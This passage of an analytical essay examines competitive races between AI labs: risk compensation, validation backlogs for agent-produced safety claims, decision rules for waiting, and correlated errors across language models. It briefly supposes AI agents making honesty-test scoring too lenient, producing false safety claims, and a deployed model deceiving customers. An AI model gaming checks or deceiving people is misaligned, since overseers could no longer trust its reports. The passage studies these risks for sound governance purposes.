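### When better safety knowledge leads to more risk

A lab could hope to escape the trade-off by using its agents to produce safety research much faster. Whether that lowers the danger depends on how rivals respond. People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is known as risk compensation, and competition can strengthen this effect.

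Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines this in a game that also avoids a common objection to the Armstrong model, that its teams choose only once. Two states learn about a technology over many periods, and in each period a state can wait or deploy a version of it. The most powerful version a state can build is the one it understands least, and so the most likely to cause a disaster. A weaker version is safer but less likely to win, and a state that waits may eventually learn enough to deploy without any risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by e, which again represents enmity and is always less than 1.

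Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys its most powerful version. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and both deploy the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back, but both states deploy their most powerful version if it catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

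Now suppose a safety advance cuts the chance that a reckless deployment causes disaster from 21% to 16%. Both states then switch from waiting to deploying recklessly. With the example's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Much larger advances do reduce the danger, because once the states are deploying their most powerful versions anyway, each further improvement only makes those deployments safer.

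Whether a safety advance lowers the risk depends partly on the enmity between the competing states. States with high enmity are already willing to take risks, so an advance is more likely to help. States with low enmity are more cautious, so a small advance has more room to do harm by encouraging them to take risks, although lower enmity never raises the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers may sometimes do better to hold back safety results until those results reduce the risk substantially.

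Their model probably exaggerates how sudden the effect is, since its states have only a few versions to choose from and so have to jump between them. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model in which companies can adjust performance gradually. In that model, risk compensation usually cancels some or all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because competing companies use it to build more powerful systems. But if companies are already pushing performance as far as is practical, every improvement in safety reduces the danger. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions.

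### A flood of claims that may be false

In all of these models, safety advances are real. A small extension of the Armstrong model, invented here for illustration, allows for claims that may be false. Each of two labs receives a claim from its agents that its next model is safe. The claim is true with probability a. If it is false, the model will cause a disaster unless validation catches the mistake. A lab that does a share s of a full check catches the mistake with probability s and fixes it at no further cost. The winner's chance of disaster is (1 − a)(1 − s), which reduces to the original model when a = 0.

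As in the worked example, enmity is 1, µ = 2 and the labs don't know either capability. S is the winner's overall chance of success. A lab that cuts validation by ε now gains εS/2 from a better chance of winning and loses ε(1 − a)/2, since the missing validation matters only if the claim is false. The gain and loss are equal when S = 1 − a, so the chance of disaster is a. Once a reaches one half, the labs stop validating altogether and the chance of disaster is 1 − a.

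| Chance that the claim is true | Share of a full check done | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 67% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 95% | 0% | 5% |

Moderately reliable claims make this race more dangerous than no claims. The more likely a claim is to be true, the less a week of validation achieves, but a lab that spends the week falls just as far behind. The chance of disaster in the table starts at 0% because two labs with enmity 1 take full precautions whenever µ is at least 2. With µ = 1, it starts at 50%, peaks at 67% when a third of claims are true, and falls below 50% only when more than half are true.

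The labs might also be wrong about how reliable the claims are. If both believe their claim has an 80% chance of being true but the real figure is 40%, they skip validation and the chance of disaster is 60%, three times what they expect. If they had known the real figure, they would have done a third of a full validation, and the chance of disaster would have been 40%.

AI agents that made validation faster would instead lower the risk in the Armstrong model. If a full check set a lab back half as far, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. In this illustration, that would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to zero in the worst case, a claim with a 50% chance of being true. So the risk depends heavily on whether a lab's agents mainly produce claims or mainly check them. Cheaper research can also speed up the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models cheaper computing power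 for AI developers and finds that the effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power increases.

### What the simple model leaves out

Some of the remaining objections make the picture less bleak. Customers may pay more for safer models, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes, which would let labs recover some of the cost of precautions. Firms that interact repeatedly can sometimes slow down together without government intervention, a possibility that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies.

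Labs may have reasons to hurry that the Armstrong model leaves out. In that model, a team with no rivals takes full precautions, so rivalry causes all of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts: preferring returns sooner, ignoring the danger to others, and competing for the prize. Only the last would disappear if a lab had no competitors.

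Race models also differ on whether a worse disaster makes rivals more careful. In the Armstrong model it does. Enmity is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, so a worse disaster lowers enmity, and lower enmity leads to more safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players race however large the catastrophe is, because winner and loser suffer it alike and it cancels out when a player compares winning with losing. The result depends on whether a lab's own restraint changes the odds of disaster. Armstrong's teams hold back because their precautions determine how dangerous their own AI is, but a lab that expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway loses that reason to wait.

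## How much ground does a lab lose by waiting for validation?

The longer a lab takes to validate its safety claims, the further it falls behind. When agents produce claims faster than people can check them, validation takes longer and longer.

### A queue that keeps growing

Suppose a lab's agents produce 100 safety claims a week and its staff can validate 20. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The backlog grows by 80 claims a week and reaches 800 after ten weeks. If staff check claims in the order they arrive, a claim made at the end of the tenth week waits 40 weeks. Each further week at this rate adds four weeks to the wait, so the lab can't plan around a fixed delay.

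More checking capacity shortens the wait, but the queue keeps growing until staff can check as many claims as the agents produce.

| Claims checked per week | Backlog after ten weeks | Wait for the newest claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 40 weeks |
| 40 | 600 | 15 weeks |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 weeks |
| 100 | 0 | None |

Faster agents, however, lengthen the wait for validation. If they produced 200 claims a week and staff still checked 20, a claim made at the end of the tenth week would wait 90 weeks to be checked.

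A sensible lab would first check the claims its next decision depends on, instead of taking claims in the order they arrive. If a model's safety case rests on 60 claims, staff could validate them all in three weeks by ignoring everything else. But someone has to pick those 60, and one of them may depend on a false claim still in the queue.

The lab could also check a random sample. If staff check 20 claims from one week and find no errors, the lab can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of that week's claims are false. After 200 checks without an error, the figure falls to about 1.5%, provided the agents' reliability hasn't changed. Sampling estimates the agents' average reliability, but it can easily miss the particular false claim that could cause a disaster.

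### When checkers lose their skill

The example assumes that staff can always check 20 claims a week. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that automation can reduce people's ability to check. Its model covers the whole economy, not AI labs in particular. In it, the cost of verifying a task is the checker's wage times the time it takes for the result to become clear, divided by the checker's experience. People verify a task only if that cost fits their budget.

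People gain experience from routine work or from practising on simulated tasks, and it fades over time. In the long run, their experience equals the time they spend on both, divided by the rate at which it fades. As agents take over routine work, people gain less experience, so each check takes more effort and they can check a smaller share of what the agents do. Catalini and colleagues call this the verification trap.

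Suppose a lab's researchers spend 40% of their time on routine research and 10% on simulated practice. If agents cut the routine part to 10%, the researchers' long-run experience falls by 60% and each check costs two and a half times as much. To prevent this, the lab would have to raise simulated practice from 10% to 40%. According to Catalini and colleagues, simulated practice can only help so much, because agents can learn to do any task that people can simulate perfectly.

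The mechanism is plausible for safety research, since someone who has never debugged an honesty test is less likely to notice that an agent has made the scoring too lenient. But the evidence Catalini and colleagues cite comes from other kinds of work. One study found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Another found that surgical trainees working alongside robots had to pick up essential skills informally. Both suggest that automation gives beginners fewer chances to learn, but neither measures how well people check AI research.

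The trap also takes effect slowly. If experience fades at 10% a year, only about a tenth of the eventual decline happens in the first year. A lab can mostly ignore the trap when deciding whether to release one model, but not if it expects to rely on human checkers for the next decade.

Labs could have AI do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues expect correlated errors to create false confidence in AI checks, so that a larger share of the work counts as verified while its quality falls. They assume this effect is large and don't estimate it.

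### A rule for waiting or acting

Even a lab that knows how long a check will take still has to decide whether the check is worth the delay. The rule below is an illustration that uses the payoffs of the Armstrong model. A lab has a finished model, an unvalidated claim that the model is safe, and one rival. As before, its own success is worth 1 to it, the rival's success 1 − e and a disaster 0, where e is enmity. The other quantities are:

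- p, the chance that the lab's system is safe if it acts now
- q, the chance that the system is safe if the lab validates the claim first
- w₀, the lab's chance of winning if it acts now
- w₁, its chance of winning if it waits
- r, the chance that the rival's system is safe.

If the rival wins, the lab's expected payoff is R = r(1 − e). If the lab acts now, its expected payoff is w₀p + (1 − w₀)R, which is the same as R + w₀(p − R). If it waits, the payoff is R + w₁(q − R). As long as q is greater than R, waiting is at least as good when

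w₁/w₀ ≥ (p − R)/(q − R).

The left side is the share of its chance of winning that the lab keeps if it waits. The right side is the smallest share that makes waiting worthwhile.

If p = 0.8 and q = 0.95, validation cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 5%. With e = 0.5 and r = 0.8, R is 0.4 and the right side is 0.40/0.55, or 73%. A lab with a 50% chance of winning should therefore wait if its chance after waiting would still be at least 36%.

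To turn this into weeks, suppose both labs expect to finish on the same day but neither can predict the dates exactly. The gap between their actual finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 weeks in a tight race and 26 weeks in a loose one. The table shows the longest wait that is still worthwhile. The first row is the base case, and each later row changes one number from it.

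| Case | Winning chance the lab must keep | Longest wait, tight race | Longest wait, loose race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 73% | 2.8 weeks | 9.1 weeks |
| Low enmity (e = 0.2) | 52% | 5.2 weeks | 16.9 weeks |
| Careless rival (r = 0.5) | 79% | 2.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Full enmity (e = 1) | 84% | 1.6 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| Weak validation (q = 0.85) | 89% | 1.1 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Lab overrates its claim (p = 0.93) | 96% | 0.4 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

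Under this rule, a lab's case for skipping validation is only slightly stronger when its rival is less careful. The share of its winning chance that a lab must keep to justify waiting rises from 73% to 79% when the rival's chance of having a safe system falls from 80% to 50%. Even if the rival is certain to cause a disaster, the share rises only to 84%, which is p/q. With these values of p and q, a lab that loses less than 16% of its winning chance by waiting should wait, whoever the rival is.

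Overrating the claim matters more. Suppose a lab in the base case has a 50% chance of winning and would keep 85% of that chance by waiting. Its expected payoff is 0.60 if it acts and 0.63 if it waits, so it should wait. If it mistakenly believes p is 0.93, it expects 0.67 from acting and goes ahead. (The 96% in the table assumes the lab's estimate of q stays at 0.95. If its confidence also raised that estimate to 0.98, the figure would be 91%.) A lab therefore needs a good estimate of p to tell whether validation is worth the time, and checking a random sample of claims can help provide one.

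How long a lab can justify waiting also depends on its starting position. In the tight race, under the base case, a lab seven weeks ahead can justify waiting 5.2 weeks, while a lab seven weeks behind can justify only 1.7. As in the Armstrong model with private capabilities, the weaker lab has less reason to be careful.

The backlog looks long compared with these times. If 100 claims arrive each week and staff check 20 in order of arrival, the newest claim's wait passes 2.8 weeks, the base case for a tight race, within five days. Checking only 60 chosen claims would take three weeks, which is still slightly too long. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models would fit within the 2.8 weeks, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would not.

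Some of the rule's assumptions make waiting look better than it would to a real lab. A lab that prefers to earn money sooner has a further reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates this preference from rivalry in its estimates of racing speed. The rule also assumes that the lab bears the full loss from a disaster. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms often find it profitable to use unverified AI work because much of the harm would fall on others. If the lab bore only half the loss, it would need to keep 84% of its winning chance to justify waiting in the base case, up from 73%.

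Other assumptions make waiting look worse. The rule holds the rival's speed fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival waits too. It also assumes the race has one winner, which is doubtful given the past few years.

### How long labs keep the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

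A lab with GPT-4's lead could have spent 40 weeks validating a claim before releasing its next model and still held the top position. A typical leader since then would have lost it long before the 40 weeks were up.

But the median measures how long a model leads, and a lab can overtake its own model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.9, on 5 March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, seven weeks later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in between, but it scored only 156.3. So labs probably hold the lead for longer than seven weeks at a time.

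Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another measure of how quickly a lead disappears. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average capability gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a frontier lab held back a finished model for four months, customers could by then probably get something about as capable from an open-weight developer, and a 40-week wait is more than twice that long.

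These figures fit a tight race better than a loose one, but a lab that loses first place hasn't necessarily lost the race. If the lead has changed hands 17 times, falling behind has usually been temporary. A lab that expects to regain the lead a few months later loses much less by waiting than one competing for a single prize. Much like low enmity, that expectation allows longer waits under the rule. The case for hurrying is stronger if one lab will eventually take a permanent lead, for instance because its AI speeds up its research so much that nobody can catch up.

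### What a benchmark lead leaves out

Leads on the index are often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with a confidence interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. Each interval is at least 11 points wide, which is more than five months of progress if 8 points correspond to four months. Some of the uncertainty probably affects both models in the same way, so Epoch may be able to compare them more precisely than the intervals suggest. Still, nobody could confidently say from these scores which lab was ahead.

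The ranking also depends on the index. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while Astra had the highest score on Epoch's.

A lead on the index is an even weaker guide to revenue, because customers also care about price, speed and how well a model works with the software they already use. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano in the same month. Nano scored 146.5, 11 points below Pro. That difference is larger than the average gap between open-weight and closed models, yet OpenAI evidently expected some customers to choose nano. The index also doesn't measure the extra sales a lab loses when it delays a new model by a few weeks, or the customers it may lose for good.

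Research speed is even harder to judge from outside, because labs can use models internally before they release them. How much a lab loses by waiting also depends on which decision it delays. Suppose a new model would make the lab's research 20% faster, and the lab keeps it out of its research for four weeks while it validates a safety claim. Using its old model, the lab does four weeks of work in that time instead of the equivalent of 4.8. With the new model, it would need about five days to do the missing work. If the new model doubled the lab's speed, the missing work would take two weeks.

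Delaying a training run can set a lab back more, because every later step that depends on the new model has to wait too. Meanwhile, staff can prepare other parts of the run. They can also switch to experiments on other models, as OpenAI's researchers did in August, though it is unclear whether those experiments were as valuable.

### The case for acting on unchecked evidence

An unvalidated claim can still be good evidence. Suppose a lab thinks, before any tests, that its model has a 60% chance of being safe. Its AI agents report 95% of safe models as safe, but also 30% of unsafe ones. A favourable report then raises the chance that the model is safe to 83%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10%. A lab that refused to act on any report its staff hadn't checked would ignore unfavourable reports as well as favourable ones, which would be reckless if the model were in fact unsafe.

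Waiting can also do harm. If customers already use a model that sometimes deceives them, and AI agents report a training method that seems to stop it, a lab that spends three weeks checking the method leaves the deceptive model in use for three more weeks. Adopting the method right away isn't automatically safer, because the old model's faults are well known and the new method's aren't. But the lab should compare the new model with the one people are using, not with a perfect one. A model that helps people find security flaws or treat diseases also does more good the sooner it is released.

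The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. But governments usually act by restricting AI, whereas labs usually act by going ahead, so when good evidence arrives slowly, that can be a reason for a government to act and for a lab to wait.

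A lab can also reduce the risk without waiting for full validation. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In the base case above, a lab with a 50% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.60 if it acts without validation, and 0.62 if it waits and its chance of winning falls to 40%. If safeguards raised the chance of a safe outcome from 0.8 to 0.9 without slowing the lab down, acting would give it 0.65. This is probably the best argument against a strict rule of validating everything first. But it depends on the safeguards working, and that claim is also unvalidated if the evidence for it comes from the lab's own agents.

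### Letting an idea mature

Charles Darwin faced a version of this choice in 1856, when someone drew his attention to a paper on new species by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. Darwin was torn between completing a full account of natural selection and publishing a short summary before anyone else published the idea. In 1858 a second parcel from Wallace convinced him that he was about to lose priority, and he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages. The Linnean Society heard both men's papers on 1 July that year.

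*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) models this choice as a game between two researchers. Each has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret, and decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. The idea is worth nothing at first, gains value as it matures, and eventually loses value because of the delay. Whoever publishes first gets the idea's value at that point, and the other gets nothing. Neither knows whether the other has had a breakthrough until one of them publishes.

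If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, each researcher waits until the growth rate of the idea's value has slowed to λ. After that, the chance of being beaten outweighs what the idea would gain. In one example, researchers discount the future at 10% a year and an idea's gross payoff grows at 5% a year. A researcher with no rival would wait 13.86 years. If there is a rival and each researcher has a breakthrough after one year on average, each waits 0.93 years and expects 9.1% of what a researcher with no rival would get.

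Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when researchers have breakthroughs more often, the threat from rivals grows and they publish less mature work. When researchers can develop ideas faster, they gain more from each month of extra work and wait longer to publish. For a lab, agents that produce new models and safety claims faster resemble more frequent breakthroughs, and agents that speed up validation resemble faster development.

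The two effects can differ in strength. Under the example's formula, doubling the rate of breakthroughs cuts the wait from 0.93 years to 0.48, while raising the growth rate from 5% to 9% lengthens it only to 0.95. This is partly because how fast a young idea's value grows depends mostly on how new the idea is.

A raw idea is worthless until its discoverer develops it, so everyone in the model waits at least a little. A lab with an unvalidated safety claim, however, can release its AI model immediately, with an 80% chance that it is safe in the base case above. Suppose that the loser gets nothing, and that a rival will be ready to release at a random time, on average in seven weeks. Each week it waits, the lab has roughly a one-in-seven chance of losing the race. If a check raises the chance of safety from 80% to 95% at a steady rate over one week, the lab gains more by finishing it than it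 risks by waiting. If the same check takes two weeks, the lab gains less each week than it risks, so it does no checking. Unlike in the researchers' example, a modest improvement in validation speed could therefore take a lab from no checking to a complete check.

If one researcher has breakthroughs more often than a competitor, the faster one lets ideas mature longer, because the slower rival poses less of a threat. As the gap widens, the slower researcher's published work becomes less mature, and under some conditions the faster one's does too. A leading lab that becomes even faster could therefore make its rivals validate less.

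Rivals can also give a lab a reason to wait. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, models two players who receive independent evidence about a risky project and compete to invest in it first. The project would be worth the same to both. When the evidence is private, a player who is about to invest first has to consider that the rival may have held back because of bad news. Players therefore gather more evidence and invest later when their evidence is more likely to be private. A lab that is about to release a new kind of model before anyone else could likewise ask why its competitors haven't released one. They may be behind, or they may have built something similar and found a problem with it.

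## Why might the lab with the most mistaken claim move first?

Suppose several labs are considering the same dangerous step, such as using a new model to help build its successor. Each has its own evidence about the danger and can act without anyone else's permission. The lab with the most reassuring evidence will tend to go first, and its evidence may look reassuring because it is wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, harmful actions happen more often than they should, even if every member means well.

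In this model, n agents consider an action with a true value V, which is negative if the action does harm. Each agent wants to act only if V is positive, but it sees only its own estimate, which equals V plus an independent random error. If V is negative, each agent has some probability p of estimating it as positive and acting. The probability that at least one agent acts is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a lone agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one acts about half the time, and with five, 58% of the time.

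The agents in this model aren't selfish, and their errors are as often pessimistic as optimistic. As a group grows, its average estimate usually becomes more accurate, but whether anybody acts depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate. One historical example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

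The winner's curse in auctions works the same way. When several companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to all of them, the company with the highest estimate usually wins and usually pays too much. With the same bell-curve errors, the highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of five is 1.16 above it. In an auction, only the winner loses money from its mistake, but a lab that wrongly clears a dangerous step can also harm its rivals and the public.

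### Several labs, one dangerous step

In a hypothetical case where each lab independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous step, the chance that at least one of three labs clears it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With five labs, it is 41%.

| Each lab's chance of wrongly clearing the step | At least one of three labs | At least one of five labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% |
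| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% |

Five labs would each need an error rate of about 2% to keep the chance of at least one error at 10%. A lab that judged its checks good enough by considering only its own chance of error has probably set its standard too low.

A lab that clears a step its rivals have rejected should also treat their decisions as evidence. Suppose a step has a 60% chance of being safe, and each lab's evidence gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the step is safe or not. A lab whose evidence indicates that the step is safe can be 93% confident that it is. If the lab then learns that two rivals examined the same step and rejected it, its confidence should fall to 14%.

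Usually the lab sees only that its rivals haven't acted, which is much weaker evidence. If each rival has a 50% chance of not having reached the decision yet, the lab's confidence should fall only to 82%.

### How a race makes the curse worse

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a lab also gains from being first. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that self-interest is a separate source of bad decisions. It adds to the errors caused by mistaken estimates. In the bell-curve model above, with a true value of −1, a lone lab acts wrongly 16% of the time, and at least one of five labs does so 58% of the time. If being first is worth 0.5 to each lab, so that a lab acts whenever its estimate is above −0.5, these figures rise to 31% and 84%.

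The first lab to act also changes the choice for the others. Suppose the step has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that would hurt everyone. If no one has taken it yet, a lab that declines avoids adding that entire risk. Once a rival has taken it, a second lab that follows adds 16 percentage points if the two risks are independent, and nothing if both models have the same flaw. The second lab is also falling behind while it waits, so it may follow without having changed its mind about the danger.

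If the other labs always followed, one false clearance would commit them all. In the three-lab case, the chance that every lab takes the dangerous step would rise from 0.1% to 27%. The least accurate lab would in effect determine how fast the more careful ones moved. They would then have less time to check the next step, which would raise their error rates.

Distrust can produce a similar result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's becomes more willing to go first as the expected catastrophe gets worse. So the players who most fear disaster and most doubt their rivals have the strongest motive to race. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different, because in the original curse model an agent that expects more harm is less likely to act. Both still depend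 on somebody being mistaken, since two labs can't each be safer than the other.

### When labs make the same mistake

The 27% and 41% figures assume that the labs' errors are independent. Labs that rely on similar models and tests will sometimes be wrong together, just as several studies inside one lab can be. The next table keeps each lab's error rate at 10% and varies how much of it comes from a flaw that affects every lab.

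| Chance of a flaw common to all labs | At least one of three wrong | All three wrong | At least one of five wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 0.1% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 4% | 21% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| 8% | 14% | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Flaws shared across labs make it less likely that at least one lab is wrong, but far more likely that all of them are. They reduce the danger if one lab's mistake would lead all the others to follow, because that first mistake is less likely. They increase the danger if the other labs would hold back, object publicly or warn a government, because sometimes all the labs will be wrong and none will object.

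Shared flaws also reduce the value of a rival's agreement. The lab in the earlier example is 93% confident that a step is safe, which leaves a 7% chance that it is dangerous. If two rivals with independent evidence also clear the step, that chance falls to about 0.1%. If 4 points of each lab's 10% error rate come from flaws that all three labs share, whether the step is safe or dangerous, the chance falls only to about 3%.

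### Do different companies' models share errors?

Nobody seems to have measured how often labs' safety claims are wrong at the same time, but researchers have measured this for the language models that increasingly produce those claims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on the other leaderboard. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were also correlated.

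Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. Two frontier labs' models would therefore be less diverse than those of two companies picked at random. When the researchers used some models to grade others, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A lab that used its own model to review a rival's safety evidence could make the same mistake.

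The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The results also give little information about how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

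Judgement tasks show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 5.1% of the 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the majority. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the majority 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

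Kohli summarises this as an effective number of independent judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could never raise that above 2.6. Some of the disagreements with the human majority may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences rather than errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a comparable result, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones in its main test and 2.9 on a dataset about safe and unsafe replies. If labs' errors about a dangerous step were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the 4% row of the table above would be roughly right.

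Predicting the danger of an untried step is closer to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three competing labs, on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Evidence is mixed on whether switching to another company's model helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models overlapped in 37% to 46%. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on calculation problems, so their failures only partly overlapped. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model, used as judges, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes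 did.

Common origins probably explain much of this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues worry about shared assumptions inside one lab, but these could also spread between labs whose safety teams read the same literature. Labs could still differ more than these figures suggest, since each also has private tests and knows its own models best.

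### Pooling evidence and deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act alone and want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

One way to reduce this risk is for labs to share evidence and reasoning before any of them decides. In the bell-curve model with a true value of −1, five agents who averaged their estimates would act wrongly only 1.3% of the time. If each decided alone, there would be a 58% chance that at least one acted wrongly. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, averaging would still lead them to act wrongly 8% of the time. For labs, the larger obstacle is trust, because a lab that reports danger might just want its rivals to slow down. Labs that share their test methods as well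 as their results may also end up with more flaws in common.

Each agent can also allow for the curse privately, as experienced bidders do when they bid below their own estimates. The agent asks what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the average action is worth nothing, four agents should each act only when their estimate is above 1. For an action worth −1, the chance that someone goes ahead falls from 50% to 9%. For an action worth +1, the chance is still 94%. This requires no communication, but it works well only if everyone does it. A lab that raised its standard alone would mostly let a less cautious rival move first.

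Agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. If three labs each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a step, a majority wrongly clears it 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5.1% of the time with the 4% chance of a common flaw. A majority can also outvote a member who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

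Scientists have deferred to a group before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. If AI labs made such decisions by vote, the result would depend on who could vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who once judged an action harmful may never have developed the ability to take it, so a vote among those who can act leaves out some sceptics. A vote among frontier labs would exclude anyone who had decided that frontier AI was too dangerous to build.

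### What deference could cost

Deference can also block steps that are safe and useful. If any one of three labs could veto a step, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one, they would block about 27% of safe steps. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic member deciding for everyone. Majority voting prevents the most optimistic or most pessimistic lab from deciding alone, but a lab with correct and unusual evidence could still be outvoted.

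History gives some support to people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have been useful mainly because past societies were too deferential. Labs that profit from moving first don't seem overly cautious in a similar way. In the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues also worry that deference helps powerful groups coordinate, as it would help members of a criminal cartel. Labs that deferred to one another could likewise use safety as a reason to avoid competing.

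Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often contain the problem. For example, he thinks a researcher with a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite a hint of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme harms, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Even there, he advises a large technology company not to rely on its own first judgement, though he doesn't say it should always hold back.

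## When do rivals slow down together, and when do they all race?

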